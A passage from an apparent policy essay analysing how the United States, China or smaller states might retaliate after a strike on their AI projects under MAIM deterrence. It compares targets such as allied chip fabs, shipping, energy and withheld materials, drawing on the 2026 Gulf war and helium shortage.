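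Covert sabotage is a poor way to send that message, though. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works even if nobody can identify the saboteur, because the risk of sabotage is itself a deterrent. But a government that does not know who attacked it does not know whose line it crossed or whom to negotiate with, and it may retaliate against the wrong state. Iran had a related problem in 2019, when it could not offer to stop attacks that it denied making.

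China may also lack one step on the escalation ladder, a limited physical attack on the United States. According to Delaney, China's long-range missiles do not seem to allow a strike that Americans would know was not nuclear. An attempt at one could therefore look like the start of a nuclear war.

China would face the same problem if the United States bombed a Chinese AI project. It could not safely bomb the American mainland in return, so it would have to choose among cyberattacks, sabotage and attacks on targets elsewhere.

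### The case for a limited reply

A state that has lost only an AI project still has its cities, trade and armed forces, and would put them at risk by retaliating heavily. In the rule for choosing a target, (1 − d) × V − R, the expected counter-retaliation R stays high as long as the attacker is holding back. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear program. The comparison supported them when they published it in September 2025, because Iran's reply to the bombing of its nuclear sites that June had been limited.

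Sabotage is also an easy way for a government to respond. A reader commenting on Delaney's review argues that officials who wanted a wider war would have to win out over both the doves and colleagues who preferred to step up existing cyber operations, which would be simpler and more discreet.

The victim may also gain more from retaliating against the attacker's own AI than against any other target. The victim most fears falling behind, and it can regain some of its relative position more directly by setting back the attacker's AI than by doing any amount of damage to the attacker's shipping.

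Delaney also thinks a settlement is possible. A government worried enough to attack a rival's project would probably accept limits on its own project in return, and most Americans care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world through AI. But if China kept racing while it sabotaged American projects, he expects the United States would escalate.

The victim's reply should also be milder if its leaders don't expect AI to decide the balance of power. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks, is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide Chinese AI work as it does Silicon Valley's. A Chinese government with that outlook might treat a ruined data center as a serious but recoverable loss.

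### The case for a wide reply

But such a government is also unlikely to be attacked, at least if its rivals share its outlook. The newsletter Import AI quotes a RAND study of preventive attack, which found the odds highest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The odds rise further if leaders expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops it first. The same beliefs would make losing an AI project seem intolerable, so strikes on AI projects are most likely when the victim has the strongest reason to retaliate.

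The simple rule gives doing nothing a value of zero, which is wrong for a government that thinks its future depends on AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that striking the attacker's shipping would do the attacker 30 units of expected harm and bring 50 units of counter-retaliation. The strike is worth −20, so the victim does not retaliate. Now suppose the victim's leaders believe that submitting would cost them 200 units of future power, and that the strike has a 15 percent chance of making the attacker stop and let them rebuild. That chance is worth 30 units, which raises the value of the strike to 10. If submitting would cost only 100 units, the strike would be worth −5 and the victim would still not retaliate. The victim's reply therefore depends heavily on its leaders' belief about the future, which no outsider can check.

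Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider preventive war especially plausible when a state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. A state that attacked a rival's AI project would have the same trouble reassuring the rival, because it would have disabled the rival's project while perhaps keeping its own.

A victim can also end up striking another sector, even if it would prefer to reply in kind, because some attackers would have no comparable AI project to hit. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia has little hope of competing. The United States could not retaliate by setting back Russian AI in any way that mattered. Iran had the same problem in the tanker war, with no Iraqi tankers to attack.

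One of Hendrycks and Khoja's own examples also gives reason to doubt that a reply would be limited. To show that deterrence can work without precise limits, they note that American generals have suggested they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. If the United States is willing to threaten that, it may answer a cyberattack on its most important AI project with more than another cyberattack.

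The comparison with Iran also looks different since February 2026, when Iran was attacked despite its earlier restraint and retaliated far more widely than before. That attack was much closer to the top of MAIM's escalation ladder than to a strike on one facility. But a state that lost a data center might also expect another strike whenever it rebuilt, and so see less to gain from restraint.

Repeated strikes may well be necessary. MIRI's essay argues that sabotage would mostly delay a project, because developers can restore a version of the model saved before the damage. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. This is a version of the Goldilocks Challenge, since light sabotage would provoke little retaliation but might not stop the project, while a campaign severe enough to stop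 it would be the hardest for the victim to accept.

### What the critics say about allies and the economy

The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr published an early critique in 2025, and Mazarr restated their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* in early 2026. They argued that the threat was not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also argued that neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. They feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watched the other with near paranoia.

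Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that states would be tempted to attack anyway, and that agreed escalation ladders and inspections would make mistaken attacks less likely. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that MAIM causes attacks, but it does not address how the victim of an attack would respond.

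MIRI's essay comes closer to addressing economic targets. In it, Abecassis thinks MAIM would probably have to rely on threats to assets outside AI, because delay alone seems too weak to deter a state that hopes for world dominance. He thinks such threats would carry a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation. He also thinks the proposal is circular. States are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects, but without inspections they may not know which projects are dangerous. They might then have to threaten something else to get them, and he expects governments to resist such blackmail.

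Retaliation is central to Mazarr's alternative. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, and to make their AI infrastructure hard to destroy by hiding, dispersing and defending it. Each would also keep the ability to retaliate "across a wide range of tools," so that no attacker could expect a strike to go unpunished. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasize resilience as a way to deter conflict over AI.

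| Work | Reply it expects or recommends | Allies and the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Khoja | The victim protects its project or backs down | Nothing about either as a target of retaliation |
| MIRI | Sabotage in return, judging by war games | Attacks on assets outside AI, but by the state that wants to stop a project |
| Delaney | The victim probably backs down, though fierce retaliation is possible | Sanctions, export controls and proxy wars, but as pressure on the leader in AI; nothing on retaliation against allies |
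| Mazarr | The victim keeps the ability to retaliate widely | Names no targets |

Mazarr's "wide range of tools" could easily include horizontal escalation, but it is unclear whether he means cyberattacks, trade restrictions or strikes on bases abroad. Delaney mentions that Americans who would rather win the race than live with MAIM could have their government commit to severe retaliation, but he does not say against what. A threat that vague might still deter, as the nuclear example suggests, but it gives partner states no warning that they could become targets.

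### War games and models

In the war games that Abecassis has observed, American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both projects slowed but neither stopped, and the exchange stayed fairly stable. He had not yet seen spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development in a game, though he calls his sample limited. This is some evidence that covert sabotage brings a similar reply. However, players risk nothing when they show restraint and don't have to face a public that has just learned of an attack.

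Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a game in which teams play governments and AI companies. In the game, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to keep the leader from deploying a radically transformative system. The game's developers say concern about such use of force has grown over time.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, published in June 2026, uses a mathematical model instead of human players. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does, although both economies would grow faster if they cooperated. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the option of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated rounds is discouraging because repetition often makes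 cooperation easier in such models. But a model of a contest between two main players offers little evidence about what happens when one can hurt the other through a third country.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also from MIRI, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate the risk of war as high in a world where states threaten to sabotage each other's AI, though they list whether sabotage would prompt further escalation as a question for research. They favor an international halt to advanced AI development, which they rate as low risk.

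In August 2026 CNAS recommended that American policymakers run an exercise to test when and how they might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. To be realistic, the exercise would have to continue after the intervention and include players representing the countries that host American forces and companies.

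## Chip plants, shipping and energy as targets after a strike on an AI project

A government choosing how to answer an AI strike would have more options than the MAIM proposals discuss. Besides the attacker's own AI projects, it could strike the allied fabs (chip factories) that supply the attacker, the ships that carry its trade, or the oil and gas installations that it and its partners rely on. It could also stop selling the attacker something it needs. None of the main proposals ranks these options, so any ranking has to draw on cases like the Iran war and on a good deal of judgment. Six questions help to compare them:

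- How much harm would the attacker's leaders feel?
- How much would the retaliator suffer itself?
- How well defended is the target?
- How soon would the harm arrive?
- Could the retaliator undo it?
- What counter-retaliation would it provoke?

The rule for choosing a target, (1 − d) × V − R, accounts for the harm to the attacker (V), the target's defenses (d) and counter-retaliation (R). After a strike on an AI project, the retaliator's own losses, how quickly the retaliation takes effect and whether it can be reversed matter almost as much. A state that wants to rebuild its project needs chips, and it may think it has only months before the attacker's lead becomes permanent.

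### Where advanced chips come from

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the best AI chips, which firms such as Nvidia design. *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026) puts TSMC's share of the world's most advanced chips at more than 90 percent. Other figures are lower because they cover more kinds of chip. *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* (Van Gerven) cites estimates by the research firm TrendForce that Taiwan has 68 percent of the world's capacity for advanced chips (the 16-nanometer class or finer) and 80 percent for production that uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest circuits.

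AI chips also need fast memory, and South Korea makes roughly two-thirds of the world's memory chips, according to The Deep Dive's *Qatar Shutdown Threatens A Third Of Global Helium Supply*. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

| Product | Main source | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Most advanced logic chips | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan | More than 90% |
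| Chips made with EUV light | Taiwan | 80% of capacity |
| All advanced logic chips | Taiwan | 68% of capacity |
| Memory chips | South Korea | About two-thirds |
| EUV machines | ASML, in the Netherlands | All sales |

Taiwan's lead is far smaller across all kinds of chips. Taiwan and South Korea each have 18 percent of total production capacity, according to industry figures that Tom's Hardware cites. Carmakers and appliance makers could still get many of their chips elsewhere if Taiwan's fabs stopped, but AI developers could not.

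### What it would take to replace Taiwan's fabs

TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told investors in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to bring to full production. That makes three to five years for a company that already knows how to make the chips. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei gave five to seven years for a company that also has to develop the manufacturing technology. He was partly explaining why new competitors would struggle, so he had a reason to stress the delay. But he was describing normal conditions, and rebuilding could take longer if many fabs were lost at once, because their owners would be ordering from the same few equipment makers and some of the engineers might be dead.

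TSMC is slowly spreading out its production. It has committed $265 billion to Arizona and plans to start making 3-nanometer chips there in 2027 and in Japan in 2028. It is also building 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years. It introduces its newest technology in Taiwan first because production has to work closely with research. TrendForce expected Taiwan's share of advanced capacity to fall only to 60 percent by 2027.

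Estimates of global losses vary with what they count. In 2021 Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that a one-year halt at Taiwan's contract chipmakers would cost electronics companies about $490 billion in revenue. Permanently replacing the capacity would take at least three years and $350 billion. TSMC now takes in more in one quarter ($40.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026) than it did in all of 2019, so the $490 billion estimate is probably much too low today. In 2024 Bloomberg Economics put the cost of a war over Taiwan at about $10 trillion, a tenth of world output, and that of a blockade at about half as much. Those figures include lost trade and financial panic as well as missing chips, so they are too high for an attack on the fabs alone, if such an attack could stay limited.

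Destroying chip plants would harm AI development slowly. An American company could finish training a model on the chips already in its data centers, but it would lose the ability to expand. The damage would come too late to affect a contest over superintelligence that is settled within months, though few other targets would matter as much if the contest takes five years.

Losing ASML's factory would take even longer to have an effect, because existing fabs could keep using the machines they have. The Netherlands belongs to NATO, and South Korea has a defense treaty with the United States, so an armed attack on either country's chip industry would risk war with its allies. R would be very high for an attack that would do little to stop AI development that year.

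### Why China might or might not spare the fabs

Attacking Taiwan's chip plants in retaliation for an American strike would also hurt China. China buys enormous numbers of foreign chips, and its electronics factories would stop without them. It also claims Taiwan as its own territory, so it would be destroying the most valuable industry on an island it hopes to govern. The attack would almost certainly start the war over Taiwan that Beijing has spent decades preparing for, at a time Beijing had not chosen.

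American export controls already limit the advanced AI chips that Chinese companies can buy, so China would lose fewer of these chips than the United States if chip plants were attacked. It might even gain in relative terms.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States has 100 units of AI computing capacity and gets 60 more from Taiwan each year. An American strike has left China with 50 units, and China adds 20 a year, 15 from its own fabs and 5 from Taiwan. After two years the United States has 220 units and China has 90, a ratio of about 2.4 to 1. If Taiwan's fabs had stopped just after the strike, the United States would still have 100 and China would have 80, a ratio of 1.25 to 1. If China also made no AI chips itself, it would still have 50, and the ratio would be 2 to 1.

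The example leaves out American and South Korean fabs, whose output would reduce the harm to the United States. But it shows why Taiwan's protection weakens as China learns to make its own chips. Export controls slow Chinese AI, but they also give China less to lose if Taiwan's fabs are destroyed.

China's wider economy still gives it a reason not to attack chip plants. Its leaders would have to care more about the ratio of AI chips than about the factories, exports and jobs that depend on ordinary Taiwanese and South Korean chips. That is plausible only if they believe that AI will soon decide the balance of power, or if a general war has already cut off the supply of those ordinary chips.

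### What the Gulf war did to chipmakers

A retaliator could also try to hurt chipmaking indirectly, by cutting off something fabs need. Iran did this in 2026, apparently unintentionally. Its strikes on Qatar and its closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut off a large share of the world's helium supply, which fabs use to cool chips during manufacturing, and much of the natural gas that Taiwan burns for electricity.

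Qatar's main gas complex supplied roughly a third of the world's helium, a byproduct of natural gas, and had been largely offline since early March, TrendForce (2026) reported in April. Spot prices rose by 40 to 100 percent within weeks. Later in March, an Iranian strike damaged helium production lines that could take years to rebuild, according to Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry*.

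Taiwan and South Korea, which make most AI chips and memory, were among Qatar's biggest helium customers. South Korea got 64.7 percent of its imported helium from Qatar in 2025, Tom's Hardware reports. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) puts Qatar's share of Taiwan's rare-gas imports, a category that includes helium, at nearly 88 percent, up from 46 percent four years earlier. A helium consultant estimated that chipmakers could store about six weeks' supply. If South Korean fabs had full tanks in early March, lost 65 percent of their deliveries and found no replacements, they would have run short after about nine weeks, in early May.

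By the end of July, chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided broad disruptions to production, according to *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026). In November a chemistry professor told Marketplace that she had heard of no plants shutting down, although about 30 percent of the world's helium supply was still missing and no affordable substitute exists (*Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*, 2026). One American chipmaker, Polar Semiconductor, said one of its three suppliers had restricted deliveries.

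The industry got through the shortage with stocks, long-term contracts and a new main supplier. Samsung and SK Hynix, the two big South Korean memory makers, signed long-term supply agreements in the spring. Wang (2026) found from customs data, in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, that the United States had become the leading source of helium and similar gases for all three countries by mid-July. Chipmakers could probably outbid many other users, since they need the gas to make very expensive products.

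Other governments made the helium shortage worse by protecting their own supply. Russia imposed temporary export controls in April (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*). China banned exports on July 10. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*, interprets the ban as a sign that Beijing expected a long disruption. Neither measure looks like retaliation. China still imports much of its helium (Li, 2026, *China reshapes helium supply chain as semiconductor demand rises*), so Iran's attack on a Gulf state hosting American forces also threatened Chinese fabs.

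Electricity followed a similar course. Taiwan imports 97 percent of its energy and generates about half of its electricity from natural gas, according to official figures in *封鎖啟示錄*, a special report by the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN. In April TSMC told investors that the government had secured enough gas through at least May. In June the state energy company, CPC, hoped Qatari gas would start arriving again in early September if the strait reopened (Liu, 2026, *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September*). The government began planning its winter fuel supply early when the conflict spread to the Red Sea, but supplies were still stable in late July (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations*).

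Taiwan paid a lot for this stability. The state power company expects its fuel costs to rise by more than NT$120 billion ($3.77 billion) in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Fuel costs estimated to increase over NT$120 billion in 2026* (2026). The government proposed a supplementary budget of NT$607.6 billion ($19.8 billion), nearly 70 percent of it for energy subsidies and investment, according to Eco-Business' *Taiwan proposes record supplementary budget*.

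TSMC hardly suffered. In April it warned that more expensive chemicals and gases might reduce its profits. But in the second quarter its revenue rose by 12 percent and its gross margin widened to 67.7 percent, and it raised its growth forecast for the year from above 30 percent to slightly above 40 percent. Its revenue that quarter was more than ten times the increase in the power company's fuel bill for the whole year.

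Causing a shortage of helium or gas is also a poor way to retaliate for a strike on an AI project, because AI would probably be affected last. A Bloomberg Economics analyst cited by Tom's Hardware noted that a helium shortage could push chipmakers to favor AI chips over less profitable ones. Buyers of phones and cars would then face shortages before AI developers did.

The fabs' resilience in 2026 is limited evidence that they could withstand a blockade, because Taiwan lost only one large gas supplier while its ports stayed open and other countries still had gas to sell. In July the former Intel chief executive Pat Gelsinger warned that a disruption to Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the world economy, and Taiwan's economics ministry rejected the warning (Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026)). The ministry's confidence fits what happened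 after the loss of Qatari gas, but it would be much harder to justify if a blockade stopped deliveries from every supplier. Taiwan had only about 11 days of gas in storage in February.

### Shipping lanes, energy and withheld materials

Disrupting shipping is the fastest of the other options, as the closing of the Strait of Hormuz showed. But advanced chips are light and valuable enough to travel by air, so the disruption would hurt the attacker's wider economy and hardly slow its AI. It would also hurt neutral countries and, if the attacker responded with a blockade, the retaliator's own trade.

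Attacks on energy can be just as fast, but their effect depends on how long repairs take. Saudi Arabia restored its oil production about two weeks after the 2019 attack, while repairs to Qatar's damaged helium lines may take years. Retaliation usually hits partners of the state that struck the AI project, because that state's own power plants are harder to reach and attacking them would endanger civilians in its homeland. Iran's threat to the Gulf's power plants in July suggests that threatening a partner's energy supply may achieve more than destroying it.

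Withholding a material, as China did with rare earths in 2025, harms industry within weeks or months and is easy to reverse, but stockpiles delay the effect and buyers start to look for other suppliers.

| | Allied fabs | Shipping lanes | Energy | Withheld materials | Attacker's AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm the attacker feels | Very high, if the loss lasts | High while fuel prices stay up | Depends on repairs | Moderate | High if its leaders prize AI |
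| Retaliator's own losses | High if it buys the same chips | High for a trading state | Low to moderate | Low at first | Low |
| Defenses | Strong, with allied forces nearby | Hard to guard everywhere | Uneven | Only stocks and other suppliers | Strong against force, less so against sabotage |
| Speed | Months to years | Days | Days | Weeks to months | Immediate |
| Can the retaliator undo it? | No | Mostly | Only by ending a threat | Yes | Partly, as developers keep copies |
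| Likely counter-retaliation | A major war | Escorts or a blockade | Severe if civilians suffer | Trade measures | More sabotage |

Fabs are the class of target where retaliation could do the most harm, but they compare worst on most of the other questions. Withholding materials has no outstanding advantage, but it also has no disastrous drawback for the retaliator, so it suits a government that wants to respond without starting a larger war. However, this option is open only to a state that dominates the supply of something important.

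### The case for hitting only AI projects

A retaliator may prefer to strike the attacker's AI projects rather than most of these targets, partly because setting them back helps it catch up. Answering an attack on a data center with an attack on the other side's data center is also easy to explain at home and abroad. International law limits self-defense to what is necessary and proportionate. It does not require a reply in kind, but such a reply is easier to defend than bombing a tanker owned by a third country. The UN resolution condemning Iran's strikes on the Gulf states suggests that a wider reply may get little sympathy.

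A state that matches the attack also shows the attacker where its retaliation will stop. After the United States dropped its largest bombs on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran fired an equal number of missiles at the American base in Qatar. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) seek a similar limit in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call physical attacks on data centers "likely unnecessary", leave threats to non-AI assets for dire circumstances, and hope that inspections could keep a conflict confined to disabling AI programs.

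The weak point of this argument is that "AI target" can be defined very broadly. Hendrycks and colleagues include chip fabs among the possible targets of covert sabotage, and their example of an escalation ladder puts the power plants that supply data centers on the same rungs as the data centers themselves. A retaliator could therefore damage an allied fab or a city's electricity supply and still claim to have hit only AI targets. The host country would probably disagree. A limit on retaliation works only if both sides agree on what it covers, and the fabs in Taiwan and South Korea are borderline cases.

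### China answering the United States

If the United States disabled a large Chinese AI project and killed few people, China would find it too dangerous to bomb the American mainland. Its realistic choices would be sabotage of American AI, export controls, and force against American partners or shipping in Asia.

The simple rule must also include L here, the retaliator's own losses when its reply succeeds. The value of each option is (1 − d) × (V − L) − R. For withheld materials, d is the chance that stocks and other suppliers defeat the embargo. All the numbers are invented.

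| China's reply | V | L | d | R | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding materials | 30 | 5 | 0.1 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Sabotaging American AI | 50 | 0 | 0.5 | 20 | 5 |
| Attacking shipping | 50 | 45 | 0.2 | 50 | −46 |
| Attacking allied fabs | 90 | 40 | 0.4 | 90 | −60 |

With these numbers, China would both withhold materials and sabotage American AI, since it does not have to choose between them. The order of the two could easily change, because sabotage would rank slightly higher if American defenses stopped only a third of attempts instead of half. The fabs' lower ranking is much more robust, because R for the fabs would have to fall from 90 to below 30 before attacking them was worth anything.

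A general war could reduce the additional harm China would suffer for attacking Taiwan's fabs enough to make an attack worthwhile. If the United States were already inflicting 70 of the 90 units of harm, attacking the fabs would add only 20, and the value of doing so would rise to 10. China might then attack them even though it had been right to spare them earlier. The fabs are therefore much safer in a limited exchange over AI than in a general war, whatever its cause.

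Export controls are the most likely part of this forecast. China has used them before, and they can hurt allied chipmakers without damaging a fab. Sabotage is also likely, though China might never admit to it. China's next step if neither got a response is far less certain. A government that believed it had lost its only chance at superintelligence might value the fabs' destruction at more than 90, and outsiders would have no good way to know.

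### The United States answering China

If China attacked an American AI project, it would probably use cyber means or sabotage, since a missile attack on the American mainland could look like a nuclear strike. The United States would then have better options than China would have after an American attack on a Chinese project. It could respond with similar attacks on Chinese AI projects, and it controls or influences much of the supply of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment that China would need to expand its own AI projects.

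Washington already restricts many of those sales, so it has less left to withhold than a few years ago. Its new position as the main supplier of helium to East Asia adds little leverage over China, because Russia can sell China helium and the experience of 2026 suggests that fabs can cope with losing a large supplier.

American strategists have proposed a distant blockade of China in a war over Taiwan, which would be a much larger response. American warships would stop vessels bound for China far from its coast, where Chinese forces are weaker, and cut off its oil and other imports. The plan does well on three of the six questions. It could do great harm, China would find it hard to defend its ships so far from home, and the United States could let trade resume whenever it chose.

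Brands, in *Will Horizontal Escalation Work?*, nevertheless doubts that a far-seas blockade would succeed, for three main reasons. Chinese leaders who had gambled on war could not back down without risking their hold on power, so they would accept a lot of economic pain. A blockade works slowly, which would give China time to consolidate what it had seized. It would also disrupt the world economy and interfere with neutral ships, so the United States might look like the side widening the war. Brands adds that China is building overland supply routes, and concludes that horizontal escalation could complement a direct defense but not replace it.

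These objections apply differently to an AI strike, which Brands was not considering. China would not be occupying territory, so it could stop without a visible retreat. If it had denied the attack, it could refrain from another without admitting anything. Its leaders would then be under less pressure to hold out than in a war over Taiwan, unless they had attacked because they thought American AI threatened their survival.

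A blockade could not recover the months the American project had lost. It might discourage a second attack, but only if China expected to suffer enough before its next chance to strike.

The objection about appearances is stronger here, because a blockade of the world's largest exporter would look far out of proportion to a failed training run, particularly if Washington could not publish its evidence of who caused the failure. Japan and South Korea would lose trade with their largest neighbor over an attack that had not affected them. China could also retaliate by embargoing all rare earth exports or stopping ships bound for Taiwan.

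The American blockade of Iran had not changed Iran's demands after almost eight months. China has a far larger economy, trades far more, and shares land borders with major energy producers, so blockading China would take many more ships and probably much more time.

Striking Chinese data centers would be faster, but it would mean bombing a nuclear power's homeland. Geist and colleagues recommend preparing several sets of targets that could be struck for similar military effects, in case a president allows few or no strikes on the mainland. They also warn that American strikes aimed at China could alarm other countries. If only AI were at stake, most presidents would have good reason to rule out all strikes on the mainland.

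Sabotage in kind, combined with tighter limits on chips and equipment, therefore does best on the six questions. A blockade is quite unlikely to come first, because it would be slow, harm the United States and its allies, and risk counter-retaliation. It is harder to predict whether Washington would stop at AI targets. If the attack had killed Americans or blacked out a city, the public would probably demand a visible response, which secret sabotage would not provide.

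### A smaller state answering either

A smaller state would probably have the least choice in how to retaliate. It may have only one large AI project and no means of meaningfully setting back American or Chinese AI. It would also need foreign chips to rebuild, so damaging allied fabs, even if it could, would prolong its own outage. Its best response depends mostly on its location and exports.

A state that supplies something scarce could withhold it. South Korea could restrict memory chips, and the Netherlands could stop servicing lithography machines. Both are American allies, so they would be more likely to do this to China than to the United States. Judged by the six questions, withholding is attractive for the same reasons as in China's case, but a small exporting country has more to lose because a few companies may account for much of its income. A large attacker could also respond with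 trade measures that a small economy could not withstand for long.

A state beside a busy shipping lane could retaliate by threatening traffic, as Iran did. This would hurt both China and the United States, though China depends more on seaborne trade and the United States has a stronger navy to respond with. Seizing one or two of the attacker's ships would be safer than closing the lane, and the state could offer to return them in a deal. But the attacker could not restore a ruined data center in exchange, so the most a smaller state could realistically hope for is compensation or a promise not to attack its next project.

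A smaller state would do better to threaten American-owned data centers in a neighboring country than to destroy them, provided the threat was credible. These sites look like fitting targets because they are used for AI and the partner state hosting them has weaker defenses than the United States, but Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers had no visible effect on American decisions.

A state with no chokepoint, no scarce export and no neighbor worth threatening might only protest and perhaps launch a cyberattack. Restraint is also sensible for some states that could do more. If the attacker has stopped after one strike, R stays high, and a small country still has its ports, power stations and government to lose.

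Predictions for this scenario are the least certain, because they differ so much from one country to another and nearly all the recent evidence comes from Iran. Iran's widest retaliation followed an attack that killed its leader and threatened its government's survival. A state that had lost only a data center would more likely behave as Iran did in 2019, when it seized a single tanker and waited for an offer.
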